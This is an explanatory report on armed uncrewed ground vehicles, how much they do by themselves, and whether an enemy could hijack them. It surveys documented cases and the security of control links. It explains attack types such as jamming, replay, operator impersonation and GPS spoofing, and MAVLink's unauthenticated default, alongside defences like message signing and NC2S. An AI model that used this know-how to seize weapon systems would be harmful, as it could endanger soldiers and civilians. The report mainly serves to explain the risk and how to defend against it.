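# Uncrewed Combat Vehicles and the Risk of Hijacked Tanks

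## What are uncrewed combat vehicles, and how much do they do by themselves?

An uncrewed combat vehicle is an armed ground vehicle with nobody on board. A driver controls some of them from kilometres away, while others use their own software to steer around trees and ditches as a soldier watches a screen. Most of those in use today are small tracked or wheeled platforms that carry a machine gun, grenade launchers or explosives. Uncrewed tanks, meaning heavy vehicles with a tank gun, are much rarer; Russia's Shturm project is one attempt to build them. Armies want uncrewed vehicles mainly because small explosive drones have made it deadly to drive or walk near a front line.

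Removing the crew also changes the security problem. Soldiers inside a tank can notice that the turret is turning the wrong way and intervene. An uncrewed vehicle receives commands over a control link (radio, satellite, mobile network or fibre), and its computers carry them out. An outsider who can send convincing commands or alter those computers may be able to hijack the vehicle, which means gaining control of its movement, its weapon or the drones it controls. Misleading the vehicle's sensors and disabling it are separate kinds of attack. The harm these attacks could do depends on how the vehicle's parts connect and which tasks its software performs.

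### The parts, from sensor to weapon

*Без единого пехотинца*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Фокус, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry lists four parts in a typical ground robotic system: the robotic platform, a ground control station, a signal relay and communications equipment. That list fits a vehicle that a person drives remotely. A vehicle that does more by itself needs more parts, and information passes through them in roughly this order.

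An uncrewed combat vehicle takes in information through its sensors, which are mostly cameras, sometimes with laser scanners, radar or satellite navigation. Some of the most useful sensors are on other machines. The operator of a small ground robot sees through a camera close to the ground, so a reconnaissance drone often supplies the view from above, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) explains.

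Perception and navigation software then uses the sensor data to work out where the vehicle can drive. The best-documented example comes from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares the software to a driver on a country road, who keeps going at the crest of a hill because roads rarely end there, but slows down on seeing a badly parked car and some orange cones. RACER's software likewise uses earlier data to predict what the sensors miss, and it drives more cautiously where those predictions are uncertain. It needs neither GPS nor a route mapped in advance. Recognising targets is a separate task, and engineers can add software for it to a vehicle that already drives itself.

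An internal network links the computers to the engine, brakes, steering and turret. Software can only drive a vehicle whose controls respond to electronic signals, but converting such a vehicle is fairly quick. Defense and Munitions describes a small US Army transport vehicle that soldiers used to steer with a hand remote on a cable. Overland AI added driving software, computing hardware and an operator's interface so that it could drive itself. The parts often come from different firms. In Defence Blog's *Six companies built an autonomous hunter-killer robot in under a week*, one company supplied two vehicles to hunt drones, and five others supplied the driving software, radar, gun, integration and command system. An army that buys such a vehicle is trusting six suppliers, and the network connects all of their products.

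The control link carries commands to the vehicle and sends back video and status reports. An enemy can jam radio and satellite links by drowning out the signal, and fibre-optic cable snags on trees and rough ground and snaps. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of war reporting from Ukraine, says Ukrainian developers are therefore trying to fit several links to each vehicle. Hills and plants also block radio signals more for a ground vehicle than for an aircraft. Designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle does when every link fails, such as stop, turn back or carry on. Engineers call this its lost-link behaviour.

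Fire control is the set of sensors, computers and switches that aim the weapon and allow it to fire. In the simplest arrangement, an operator looks through a camera beside the gun, turns the turret and sends the command to shoot. A more automated system can find and track the target on its own, leaving a person only to send that command. A device called an interlock can block the weapon from firing until some condition is met, even after the command is sent.

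The weapon is often interchangeable. A technician at a RACER trial told visitors that soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets on the vehicles, which he called "super modular platforms", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A ground vehicle that launches drones needs a second link, from vehicle to drone, to command them. Drones can also carry ground vehicles. Ukrainian heavy drones have picked up armed ground robots and set them down behind Russian positions.

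### Three levels of control

In remote operation, a person drives the vehicle and aims its weapon over the control link. Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle does some tasks itself, such as driving or searching, while a person watches and can step in. In autonomous engagement, the vehicle, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

These levels describe individual tasks better than whole vehicles. The same vehicle may drive itself, search for targets under supervision, and be unable to fire until a person approves. An attacker who takes over the driving software of such a vehicle does not necessarily control its gun.

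### Ukraine: many robots, mostly unarmed work

Ukraine has by far the largest documented ground-robot effort, and most of it is transport. Its forces logged 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The October total counts supply and evacuation runs. The monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) rise throughout and add up to about 171,000 missions over ten months. Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that typical loads weigh 200 to 300 kilograms and that the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by mid-2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

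These are the ministry's own numbers. Units record missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and earn points for each success that they can spend on equipment. This gives them a reason to record every success but not their failed runs. The count therefore shows how widely the robots are used, but not how often they get stuck, lose their link or are destroyed by drones.

Armed missions are a small fraction of this. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put the number of assaults at "dozens" in September 2026 and described a robot with a turret as a "remotely operated assault unit". Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reported that Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade claimed such an attack near the village of Lyptsi as early as December 2024. (FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small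 aircraft that a pilot flies through their camera, often carrying explosives.) In April 2026 President Zelensky said that uncrewed systems alone had taken a position and prisoners. That summer a Ukrainian assault regiment published footage of robots firing heavy machine guns at Russian troops, and its soldiers said that every ground robot returned to base, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. Another robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, though that account, too, rests on the word of Ukrainian forces.

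The heaviest Ukrainian example is makeshift. Ukraine's Third Army Corps packed BTR-60 armoured personnel carriers with explosives and drove them by remote control as bombs during Operation Vivaldi, its offensive that ended in October 2026. The war correspondent David Axe mentions them in Акс (2026), *Роботи замість піхоти*, the Ukrainian translation of his article. An armoured carrier weighs many times more than the usual robot, but a person still steered it and chose where it should explode.

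The attack that drew the most attention came at the end of October. Russian channels published footage that they say shows 28 Ukrainian ground robots advancing near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen carried two single-shot AT4 grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried only explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and destroyed them with drones. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the drones defeated the robots and calls the attack the largest confirmed one of its kind.

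Calling this assault "confirmed" overstates the evidence. As of 6 November, Defence24 had found no Ukrainian statement about it, and it treats both the number of robots and the result as open. The accounts disagree on the date (28 October, or no later than the 30th) and on the place, which some give as the Lyman sector and Axe gives as a village in Kharkiv region. The video does not settle whether any robot came close enough to shoot. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* calls the assault the first in history by robots alone, but Khartiia's attack nearly two years earlier contradicts that claim. According to the article, remote control spared Ukrainian infantry, and Russian electronic warfare is the main obstacle to larger attacks of this kind.

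Russia also has armed ground robots. Its troops used tracked platforms with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024, and its earlier Uran-9 was more heavily armed. According to Фокус, no Russian attack using dozens of ground robots at once has been confirmed.

### RACER: software that drives, people who fire

American programmes have put more effort into the driving. DARPA (2022) set its RACER programme the goal of crossing rough terrain at least as fast as a human driver, and named robotic combat vehicles as an intended use. The resulting software runs on any vehicle with suitable sensors. DARPA has installed it on a light Polaris off-road vehicle and a heavier platform with the chassis of Textron's M5, which Textron also offered as an armed robot.

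In October 2025, Army engineers used the heavy platform to bring up a mine-clearing line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield. A month later, a cavalry regiment sent the light vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a large exercise in California. Stuart Young, RACER's programme manager, said such a robot could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. He also said adapting the software to unfamiliar terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. DARPA supports these claims with a sergeant's praise, but does not report how far the vehicles drove or how often a soldier had to take over.

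An exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 combined weapons and target search. The fullest account is OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report that draws on the Army's own article. An operator received a simulated warning from satellite images and gave the mission to four vehicles, three of which carried a drone. Setting the route only required marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then worked out the terrain with their own sensors. One drove ahead, detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward to the ridge.

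The vehicles moved, searched and tracked by themselves. For each detection, the system sent a person a cropped image from the robot's camera, and that person decided what to do. "They don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," said Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA.

This is supervised autonomy, with a human deciding on every shot. It worked at least once, on a range, against targets that the organisers had placed. The Army has published no hits, misses or response times, so there is no way to tell how many targets the software overlooked, how many false ones it offered, or how long the operator looked at each picture before deciding. The operator also relies on an image from the vehicle, so false data on board could mislead the person as well as the machine. DARPA plans another test in December, this time with feedback from soldiers.

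Other American projects divide the work between soldiers and machines in a similar way. An artillery brigade tested DeepFires, an uncrewed rocket launcher, at Fort Irwin in 2026. The launcher and a robotic ammunition carrier followed a crewed command vehicle, where soldiers planned the mission. Tactical decisions stay "entirely in the hands of the crew", according to EIN Presswire's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*. The test involved one launcher, but Spider's Web's *Jedna załoga, cztery wyrzutnie. Amerykanie robotyzują artylerię* (2026) reports that the Army wants one command vehicle to control up to four. That would require fewer soldiers, but it would also give an attacker who broke into one control station access to four launchers.

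### The blurred cases

The human role is hardest to see in defence against drones. In August 2026 the company Forterra demonstrated a converted Ford pickup that clears mines and can drive itself. Drones attacked it during an exercise at Fort Bragg, and an automated turret on the truck destroyed them while the truck kept driving. Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026) does not mention whether a person approved the shots. This matters because an incoming drone leaves little time for a person to approve a shot.

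The closest publicly known approach to a kill with no human step is a California test by Scout AI, an American start-up, which Jacobs describes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. After somebody entered a command phrase, a large AI model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on an off-road vehicle and its drones. The vehicle, which had no gun, drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them blew up a parked truck, all without human intervention along the way. By the definition above, that comes close to autonomous engagement, although a person started the mission and the target was an empty truck on a closed site. Scout AI expected to need at least another year before the system was ready for use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and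 securely.

Side by side, the cases differ most in the last column:

| Case | Who drives | Who finds the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian assault robots | Operator | Operator, often with a drone's help | Operator |
| DeepFires launcher | Software, behind a crewed vehicle | Crew | Crew |
| RACER vehicles at Fort Knox | Software | Software | Operator, shot by shot |
| Forterra's mine-clearing truck | Software or operator | Automated turret | Not reported |
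| Scout AI's test | Software | Software | Software, after an opening command |

### Other armies, and tanks that command drones

Elsewhere the public evidence consists mostly of exhibits and announcements. China drove armed ground robots through Beijing in its September 2025 parade. Israel's defence ministry presented a Medium Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2022, with a 30 mm gun and a compartment for drones. Estonia's Milrem Robotics has built a tracked vehicle, the Type-X, for turrets with guns of a similar size, and South Korea's Hanwha Aerospace offers a small wheeled carrier that can mount a remotely operated machine gun. Parades and trade fairs show that these vehicles exist, but reveal little about how much the software does and even less about who would approve a shot.

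The likelier next step for heavy armour is a crewed tank that commands uncrewed machines. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall unveiled its KF51 Panther in 2022. It has room for a fourth crew member, who could operate drones, and an optional launcher for explosive drones. The US Army had tried a related idea by 2020, using modified Bradley fighting vehicles in its experiments with robotic vehicles. The US Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (2020) reports that soldiers in those trials wanted better sensors on the robots. Because a tank of this kind is also a control station, someone who compromised its electronics might gain access to the drones even without access to the tank's own gun, which a crew still guards.

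### What "autonomous" means in official statements

By early November 2026, no army had publicly shown a tank that detects and destroys targets without a human decision. Headlines can give the opposite impression because officials and companies use "autonomous" to mean very different things.

"Autonomous" often means only that no crew is on board, or that the vehicle steers itself. DeepFires is an "autonomous launcher" whose crew makes the decisions from another vehicle. Overland AI (2025) calls its ULTRA vehicle "fully autonomous" in a press release about soldiers who planned its missions and changed them while they were under way. The Army uses more careful language in places. Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, calls the RACER vehicle "semi-autonomous", and the Army's headline for the Fort Knox trial used the phrase "command-controlled robotic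 lethality". The looser usage is old. Osborn, in *Soldier-Controlled Autonomous Robots Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets*, wrote about "autonomous ground drones", which were four refurbished M113 troop carriers that attacked only when people directed them to.

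## What counts as hijacking a military vehicle, and has it happened?

Journalists use "hacked" loosely, so a report of a hacked drone may mean that an enemy flew it away or only that somebody watched its video. The difference is important for an armed vehicle, because seeing the video does not let an enemy aim the gun. An attacker may want any of five outcomes, and each requires a different kind of access.

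### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What the attacker achieves | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Command (hijacking) | The vehicle, its weapon or its drones carry out the attacker's orders | A way to issue orders that the vehicle accepts as genuine, through the control link, the control station or the onboard computers |
| Misdirection | The vehicle or its operator acts on false information, such as a wrong position | A way to put false signals or images in front of the sensors, often without entering the computers |
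| Disablement | The vehicle stops, loses contact or cannot fire | In the simplest case, a jammer within range |
| Theft of data | The attacker learns what the vehicle sees, where it is or what its operators plan | A readable signal, or a stolen account on the owner's network |
| Capture and reuse | The attacker holds the vehicle and can study, repair or copy it | People who reach the vehicle before its owner does |

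Hijacking is the most demanding kind of attack because the attacker has to gain access to the vehicle's controls, learn which commands do what, and stop the real operator from overriding them. To use a gun effectively, the attacker also needs the vehicle's camera feed. Even then, the attacker may control only the driving and not the gun.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the Pentagon classifies access to weapon systems. An insider has both a login and physical access. A near-sider can touch the system but has no right to use it, like a visitor on a tour of a warship. A remote user has neither a login nor physical access. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

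That weakness matters more when nobody is on board to guard the vehicle. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* that two local people on bicycles stopped to help and pulled the robot out of the mud with a rope. A Russian patrol that got there first could have taken the robot or tampered with it.

An operator whose video has frozen cannot easily tell whether a robot stopped because it broke a track, drove into jamming or received a stop command from the enemy. Russia's Uran-9 and Shturm have reportedly lost contact with their operators, but a link can fail without any attacker.

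One outcome can lead to another. Stolen data may help an attacker work out how to issue commands, and a misdirected vehicle may end up in enemy hands. An attacker might use convincing false position signals to lead a vehicle far off its route. That comes close to hijacking, but it is still misdirection, because the attacker cannot give the vehicle a new task or use its weapon.

An attacker can stop a tank without taking control of it. In a US Army exercise in California, soldiers jammed the radios of an attacking tank force and broke into its networks. "These tanks had to stop, dismount, get out of their protection," Captain George Puryear said, according to IBTimes UK, quoting the trade magazine Defence Systems. Only the tanks' own crews drove them. An uncrewed tank in the same position would have depended entirely on what it was programmed to do when it lost its control link.

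### Confirmed in public: the Jeep and the Predator video

The best-documented remote takeover of a road vehicle was a 2015 demonstration in which two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took partial control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist was driving it. They could shut off the engine and control the brakes. According to GAO, they had studied the Jeep's software and the internal network that connects its control units, and they reached that network through a component with an internet connection.

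Few cases have better evidence. Miller and Valasek published their work, a witness was in the car, and the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. At the time, however, they could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse, and they had prepared at length on the same model. The Jeep had no weapon, but its layout resembles that of an uncrewed combat vehicle in that a part that communicates with the outside world shares a network with the engine and brakes. Unlike an uncrewed vehicle, a Jeep has a driver, who can notice the trouble and may be able to respond.

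The Predator case involved an armed US drone that pilots fly remotely. In late 2008, American soldiers in Iraq arrested a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US drones, and in July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops. Isegoria's blog post *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009) takes these details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The militants had used software costing about $26 to pick up an unprotected video signal.

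IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that officials also said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised control of the drones. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that a defence official, speaking anonymously, then confirmed the problem and said the military had fixed it. The evidence for theft of data is therefore strong, but the assurance about control comes from the military that owns the drones.

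In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a computer scientist at Columbia University, judging from the outside, suspected three reasons the Predator's video was not encrypted. Encrypting video was difficult when engineers designed the drone, managing the secret keys is a burden, and both cost money. Similar pressures apply to cheap ground robots, which armies buy by the thousand and expect to lose.

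The Wall Street Journal's headline used the word "hack" for what insurgents did to the drones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected that such words made people imagine Iraqi fighters commandeering Predators and their Hellfire missiles. The militants had only received a broadcast, though it could still help them, for example by showing which places the Americans were watching.

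### Confirmed by officials, with the details secret: weapon tests and the Stryker

GAO's 2018 report contains the best public evidence that outsiders can take command of military weapons. It reviews the Pentagon's cybersecurity tests of selected weapons from 2012 to 2017, mostly systems still under development. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw in real time and manipulate the system. Similar access to a vehicle driven from a control station could amount to hijacking.

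The testers seldom needed sophisticated methods. Many systems had poor passwords, and some still used the defaults that came with commercial software. In one case, an earlier test had found 20 vulnerabilities and the programme had corrected only one. The new testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution, and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to apply it.

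Operators often did not notice intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making "noise". When testers rebooted a system to put it out of action, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. People who drive ground robots are used to bad connections and might also mistake an attack for a routine fault.

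Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this. A real adversary can spend months or years on a target, while one test team had 41 hours, and the extra information partly makes up for the shorter time. This rebuttal is stronger than the officials' objection when the enemy is a foreign state, which can steal design documents and take its time, but the officials may have a point about a small militia.

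GAO did not name the weapons and left out details that could identify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was a ground vehicle or whether a tester could have fired anything. GAO also cautioned that each finding applies to one system on one date, and that developers may have fixed the problem before the weapon reached troops.

In a follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), GAO found that programmes were testing more during development. However, three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at the time of award, even though the Pentagon warns buyers in its own guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". Defense Daily reports that the five included a ground vehicle.

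GAO recommended that the services tell their programmes how to write such requirements into contracts. The Army issued guidance in March 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials told GAO that they expect to finish their guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

The best-known official finding about a named armoured vehicle concerns the Stryker Dragoon, an eight-wheeled troop carrier with a 30 mm cannon in an unmanned turret that the crew operates from inside the vehicle. "Adversaries demonstrated the ability to degrade select capabilities" of the Dragoon, according to *Stryker ICV-D*, part of the 2018 annual report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Most of the vulnerabilities were older than the new turret, so they probably affected other Strykers too. DOT&E did not publish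 which capabilities were degraded or how.

Readers disagreed about who the "adversaries" were. Army Times' *Can the Army's Strykers be hacked* (2019) reported that the problems "were not simply revealed in testing". In *Army Hires Company To Develop Cyber Defenses For Its Strykers* (2020), Trevithick thought it very possible that the word meant Russian forces in Europe, and less likely that it meant American troops playing the enemy.

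DOT&E's account suggests that the finding came from a test. It lists an "Adversarial Assessment" that the Army's test command carried out in April 2018, during a field trial of the Dragoon at Hohenfels in Germany, and includes the finding among the results of the trials. A year later, as Trevithick notes, DOT&E wrote of the whole Stryker family that "government testing revealed cybersecurity vulnerabilities". DOT&E never identified the adversaries, so this remains an inference, but it is better supported than a Russian attack.

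Under either reading, the attackers degraded some of the vehicle's functions, but DOT&E did not report that they drove a Stryker or moved its turret. To address the problem, the Army paid the security company Shift5 $2.6 million in November 2020 for prototype protection kits. Trevithick criticised how long it had taken to get that far.

### Disputed: Iran's RQ-170

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. President Obama said publicly that the United States had asked for it back, so nobody seriously disputes the capture, but the two governments disagree about how Iran got the drone.

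Iranian officials credited their electronic warfare forces with capturing the drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's link and then spoofed its satellite navigation, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction and said they had no sign of hostile action.

The drone's good condition fits Iran's account better than it fits an uncontrolled crash, but it does not rule out a malfunction followed by a glide to the ground. Spoofing of this kind is physically possible, as a University of Texas team showed in 2012 when it misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false GPS signals. But military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake, and Iran has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

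Even if the engineer's account is accurate, Iran only misdirected the drone before capturing it. He said the specialists gave the drone a false position and its own software landed it. Iran did reuse what it captured, and in 2014 it presented an aircraft that it described as a working copy.

### One side's word: drones over Ukraine

Reports of takeovers from the war in Ukraine mostly come from the side that claims the success. In July 2026 Вести, the Russian state broadcaster's news site, published *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени* ("Russian soldier penetrated Ukrainian drone's system in real time", 2026). Its source, the Russian war correspondent Aleksandr Sladkov, said he had sat next to a soldier who saw everything through an approaching drone's camera, as an "invisible virtual passenger". That describes intercepting video, as in Iraq, rather than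 controlling the aircraft. The claim rests on Sladkov's word, with no known Ukrainian or independent confirmation.

Ukrainian hackers got much further into Russian systems, according to their own side. РБК-Украина's *Полгода шпионили за дронами РФ* (2026) relays a report by InformNapalm, a pro-Ukrainian investigative group. From mid-2025 to February 2026, hackers from a centre named Fenix reportedly broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian soldiers and watched the monitoring systems that drone operators use. They passed routes and mission data to Ukrainian forces, which used the information to bring down drones and, according to InformNapalm, to strike Russian control points.

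InformNapalm acknowledged that the hackers could not steer the drones. This makes its account somewhat more believable, since a claim of control would have been more impressive. Its published evidence includes pictures from Russian operators' screens. In February 2026, President Zelensky sanctioned Belarus's leader over relay stations for Russian drones, which supports what InformNapalm wrote about the relays but does not confirm the break-in.

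Even so, some readers will believe that Ukraine hijacked Russian drones. Forsal.pl's *Rosja odsłoniła się z nową strategią*, a Polish article about the same operation, has the translated subheading "Hackers took over the systems of Russian drones", but the text below it describes stolen accounts, intercepted chats and surveillance of the operators.

### Has anyone hijacked an armed ground vehicle in combat?

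As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case. Both claims from Ukraine concern aircraft, and neither involves taking command of the aircraft. The closest evidence for ground vehicles comes from trials and demonstrations, such as the Jeep demonstration, the Stryker assessment and a Norwegian experiment on a THeMIS, a tracked military robot from Estonia.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that hijackings are not frequent. Ukrainian ground robots now run tens of thousands of missions a month, both armies film constantly, and Russia would want to publicize footage of a Ukrainian robot turning its gun on Ukrainian troops. If hijackings happened every week, some footage would probably have come out. But few of the robots' missions are assaults, and a handful of hijackings among those could easily stay hidden.

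Russia may also have had little reason to try. By Axe's account, drones were enough to stop the robot assault near Lyman. When a small explosive drone can destroy a robot, breaking into its electronics is slower and less certain. An uncrewed tank would be far more valuable to capture, so the record so far is a poor guide to what an enemy would attempt against one.

Hijackings can go unreported for several reasons. The owner may never find out, like the operators who mistook the testers' attack for an ordinary crash. A robot that drove off in the wrong direction and blew up would probably count as an ordinary loss. An army that finds out has good reason to keep quiet, because announcing the hijacking would reveal to the enemy which weakness worked. The attacker also has reason to keep quiet, because a method works only until the other side fixes the flaw.

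In the United States, outsiders may soon learn less about weapons' shortcomings than they did about the Stryker's. The Pentagon sharply cut the civilian staff of DOT&E in 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office has less capacity to oversee its 173 weapon programmes. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also warned of a growing risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

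## Could an attacker take over the control link?

The control link is the part of an uncrewed combat vehicle that an enemy can reach most easily from a distance, because a radio signal arrives at every antenna within range. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can take over a vehicle that never checks who sent a command. Properly checking every command makes forgery practically impossible, so an attacker then has to block the link or get hold of equipment that the vehicle already trusts.

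### What each attack achieves

Jamming can block the control link, but it doesn't let the attacker command the vehicle, which falls back on its lost-link behaviour. It can still help a hijacker if the vehicle switches to a backup link with weaker protection. *SoK*, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's survey of almost 1,900 studies on the security of uncrewed vehicles, warns that extra links meant to make a vehicle more resilient often create this weakness.

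Eavesdropping gives an attacker information, as it did when militants in Iraq watched video from Predator drones. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the signal but does not hide that somebody is transmitting, and the pattern of traffic between several vehicles can reveal which one is leading or relaying.

In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine order and transmits it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to understand the recording and the vehicle will decrypt the copy like the original. A replay can only repeat what the operator has already ordered, but a second "drive forward" at the wrong moment could drive a vehicle into a ditch or let the enemy capture it.

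An attacker who impersonates the operator can send the vehicle new orders and command everything the link controls. To do this, the attacker must know how the messages are built and, if the vehicle authenticates them, have the secret key. In one variant, the attacker intercepts the operator's orders and changes them before they reach the vehicle.

An attacker who captures a control station also gains full command of the vehicle without having to break the link's protection, because the station's keys are genuine. TechRadar's *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* points out that operators who use short-range radio or fibre have to stay fairly near their vehicles. This puts their stations within reach of an enemy advance.

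### How a receiver recognises a genuine command

Encryption scrambles an operator's order, such as "turn left", so that outsiders cannot read it. US policy requires encryption on all command links of unmanned national security systems, according to *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy*, a supplier's article in the trade publication Military & Aerospace Electronics. But encryption does not by itself prove who sent the order, and some encryption methods let an attacker alter a scrambled message without being able to read it.

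Message authentication lets the vehicle check that a message came from its control station and was not altered on the way. The station and the vehicle hold the same secret key. The station uses a mathematical function to compute a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching tag, and changing even one character of the message makes the old tag wrong.

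A freshness check guards against replayed messages. The station puts the time or a running number into each message before it calculates the tag, so an attacker cannot update an old recording without making the tag invalid. The vehicle rejects messages that are too old or that it has already received.

If every device in a unit shares one key, anyone who captures a single robot can pose as any other device, including the control station. Certificates avoid this. Each device has a private key, which it never sends, and a matching public key, and a trusted authority signs a certificate that ties the public key to that device. An enemy who extracts the private key from a captured robot can then pose only as that robot.

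If an enemy obtains a device, the owner can revoke its certificate by publishing a signed list of certificates that other devices should reject. This works only if someone notices the loss and the list reaches the vehicle.

### MAVLink: a link that accepts strangers

MAVLink is a widely used format for messages between uncrewed vehicles and their control stations. ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots, both use it. Armies buy commercial vehicles with this kind of software because the vehicles are cheap and quickly available. There seems to be no public count of armed ground vehicles that rely on MAVLink.

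*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that the first version of MAVLink has no authentication or encryption. A vehicle can check that a command arrived undamaged and was addressed to it. But nothing in the message depends on a secret, so the vehicle cannot distinguish an attacker's command from the operator's. In *MAVSec* (2019), Allouch, Cheikhrouhou, Koubâa and colleagues warned that an attacker could use this weakness to take control of a drone away from its control station.

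The second version of MAVLink added an optional signature, a 48-bit authentication tag described in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*. The tag is mathematically strong enough for a battlefield robot, since there are about 281 trillion possible tags and an attacker trying a thousand a second would need some 4,500 years on average to guess the right one.

But owners have to turn the signature on, because it is off by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Even then, PX4 accepts every message until the owner also loads a key. A unit could easily turn on the protection, forget the key and believe its vehicles were safe. In March 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the missing default protection as a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, because without signing anyone with access to the MAVLink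 connection can send any message, including some that give access to the autopilot's own software. GAO's testers found a similar problem with default passwords in American weapons.

Signing has limits even when it is on. It does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them. PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, which stops remote attackers from installing their own, but it stores the key on a memory card that anyone who reaches the vehicle can take. The replay check is also weaker after an abrupt loss of power, because the autopilot may restart with an old record of the time. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute, which would largely fix this problem.

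How many vehicles one stolen key exposes depends on how the owner distributes keys. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes signing as requiring a single key for all devices. MAVLink's documentation allows a separate key for each connection, though its standard libraries support only one per link. An army that gave each robot its own key would limit what an enemy gains from capturing a robot.

### A Portuguese design for army vehicles

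In November 2025, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro described a more ambitious remedy, an architecture called NC2S, in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*. They developed it within a Portuguese Army project to turn the M113 troop carrier into a robot. Their starting point is that military radios already encrypt traffic and resist interception, but cannot stop a captured station from giving orders. NC2S therefore separates a device's identity from its permission to command.

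Before a mission, the unit brings all its devices together in a secure place. An offline authority gives each one a certificate and a private key. Each device also receives the commander's public key, the rules for the mission and an empty list of revoked devices.

The commander then signs a credential for each link. Each credential specifies the station, the vehicle, what the station may do, and the start and end times. One station might have permission to drive a vehicle while another may only watch its video and status reports. A stolen credential won't work for a different vehicle or after the end time.

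When a station connects to a vehicle, the two check each other's certificates and the vehicle checks the credential. They compare clocks and create two fresh keys, one for each direction. From then on, every message m has the form

m = (type, payload, T, HMAC_K(type ‖ payload ‖ T))

where T is the time of sending, K is the key for that direction, ‖ means "joined to", and HMAC is a standard function for calculating the tag. The vehicle recalculates the tag, discards duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window, and checks that the credential permits this type of order. A message that fails any of these tests has no effect.

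A station cannot give itself permission to drive. The commander transfers control in one of two ways. To cut off the old station entirely, the commander revokes its credential, and the new station connects from scratch. If both stations are already connected, the commander sends the new station a credential that lets it drive and the old station one that only lets it watch.

All this runs in small add-on programs that wrap and unwrap ordinary MAVLink messages, so an army would not need to rewrite the autopilot or the control software. The protection adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds of computing time per message.

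### What the Portuguese tests measured

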